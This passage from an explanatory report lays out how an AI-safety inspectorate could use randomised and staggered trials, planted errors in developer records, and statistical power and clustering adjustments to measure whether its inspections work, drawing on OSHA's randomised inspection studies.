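An inspectorate can still measure whether its visits improve the processes that are supposed to prevent harm. The inspectorate in the earlier worked example would have 40 processes to compare instead of five companies. It could pair similar processes within each company and choose one from each pair at random for inspection, leaving out any process too dangerous for its inspection to be delayed. Without pairing within companies, inspection could look effective just because more of the inspected processes belonged to one well-run developer.

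Forty processes are too few if inspectors only record whether each one passes. Suppose half of the uninspected processes fail a later check. A trial with 20 processes in each group would probably detect a fall in the failure rate to 10%. Detecting a fall to 45%, about the proportional improvement the OSHA studies found, would take roughly 1,560 processes in each group. The inspectorate therefore needs to count many events within each process.

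One way is for the inspectorate to plant errors in a copy of a developer's records, for example by attaching a test result to the wrong version of a model or by counting time-outs as failures, as developer B did. It could also stage a harmless action by an internal agent that ought to trigger an alert. It would then record how many of these staff caught and how quickly. A few people at the company would have to know about each one and remove it before anyone relied on it for a real decision. The inspectorate could also plant errors in the files its own inspectors review, to find out how much they miss.

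Suppose it plants 20 errors in each of ten inspected and ten uninspected processes. Staff catch 75% of those in the inspected processes and 60% in the others, a difference of 15 percentage points. If all the errors were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 6 to 24 points. But errors in the same process meet the same staff and software, so their results will be alike. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the 200 errors in each group carry only as much information as

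200 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 69

independent ones. The interval then widens to between roughly zero and 30 points. Planting ten errors in each of 20 processes per group would use the same number of errors but narrow it to between about 3 and 27 points. The inspectorate should therefore spread its errors widely, which also makes it harder for staff to learn what a planted one looks like.

An inspectorate that is unwilling to leave any process uninspected could stagger its inspections. It could put 20 processes in random order, inspect five each quarter, and compare those already inspected with those still waiting. A new model or a reorganisation would be less likely to distort the result, because it would affect both groups. The order should stay secret, because a team that knows its turn is next may improve early and make the visit appear to have no effect. If a tip or an incident suggests danger,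 the inspectorate should inspect that process at once and drop it from the evaluation.

The inspectorate could also compare two kinds of inspection without leaving anyone uninspected. The Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration’s Site-Specific Targeting Program* describes a trial at 2,520 worksites that covered warning letters as well as inspections. An AI inspectorate could similarly assign some processes to a remote check and others to a visit, or vary whether it gave notice.

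Improvements to one process may spread to others at the same company. If inspectors criticise how a developer approves its tests, managers may also change how they approve security measures. That is good for safety, but it shrinks the measured effect of inspection because the uninspected processes used for comparison improve too. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2017) used OSHA's randomised inspections to look for such spillovers at a company's other sites. An evaluation of AI inspections could check whether uninspected processes changed more when they shared a manager with an inspected one.

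The choice of measure needs as much care as the choice of processes.

| Measure | How to collect it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that staff catch | The inspectorate plants the same kinds of error in both groups | Staff learn to recognise planted errors |
| Required tests run on the released version | Compare test logs with the model's digital fingerprint | Staff run the tests but ignore the results |
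| Time from an alert to a person's decision | Automatic time records from the monitoring system | Staff close alerts quickly without reading them |
| Incidents that the company reports | The regulator's register | Better reporting looks like worse safety |
| Compliance score | Inspectors grade both groups at the end | Records improve but safety does not |

Planted errors are probably the best main measure, because the inspectorate knows how many there are and the company can't improve its result simply by writing better documents.

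The inspectorate should publish its analysis plan before it sees any results, as Johnson and colleagues did. Before they looked at which workplaces OSHA had picked, they simulated 500 lotteries on the data. They then chose the method of analysis that most reliably found no effect in these simulated lotteries, which could not have had one. An AI inspectorate could do the same with its list of processes. It has more need to, because it has so few processes that a small change in method could change the result from failure to success.

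Such an evaluation need not be expensive. According to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), the federal study cost only about $153,000 because it used records that OSHA and others already collected. AI regulators do not yet have equivalent records, so they should require developers to keep the test logs and alert times from the start. Otherwise the first round of inspections will have no baseline.
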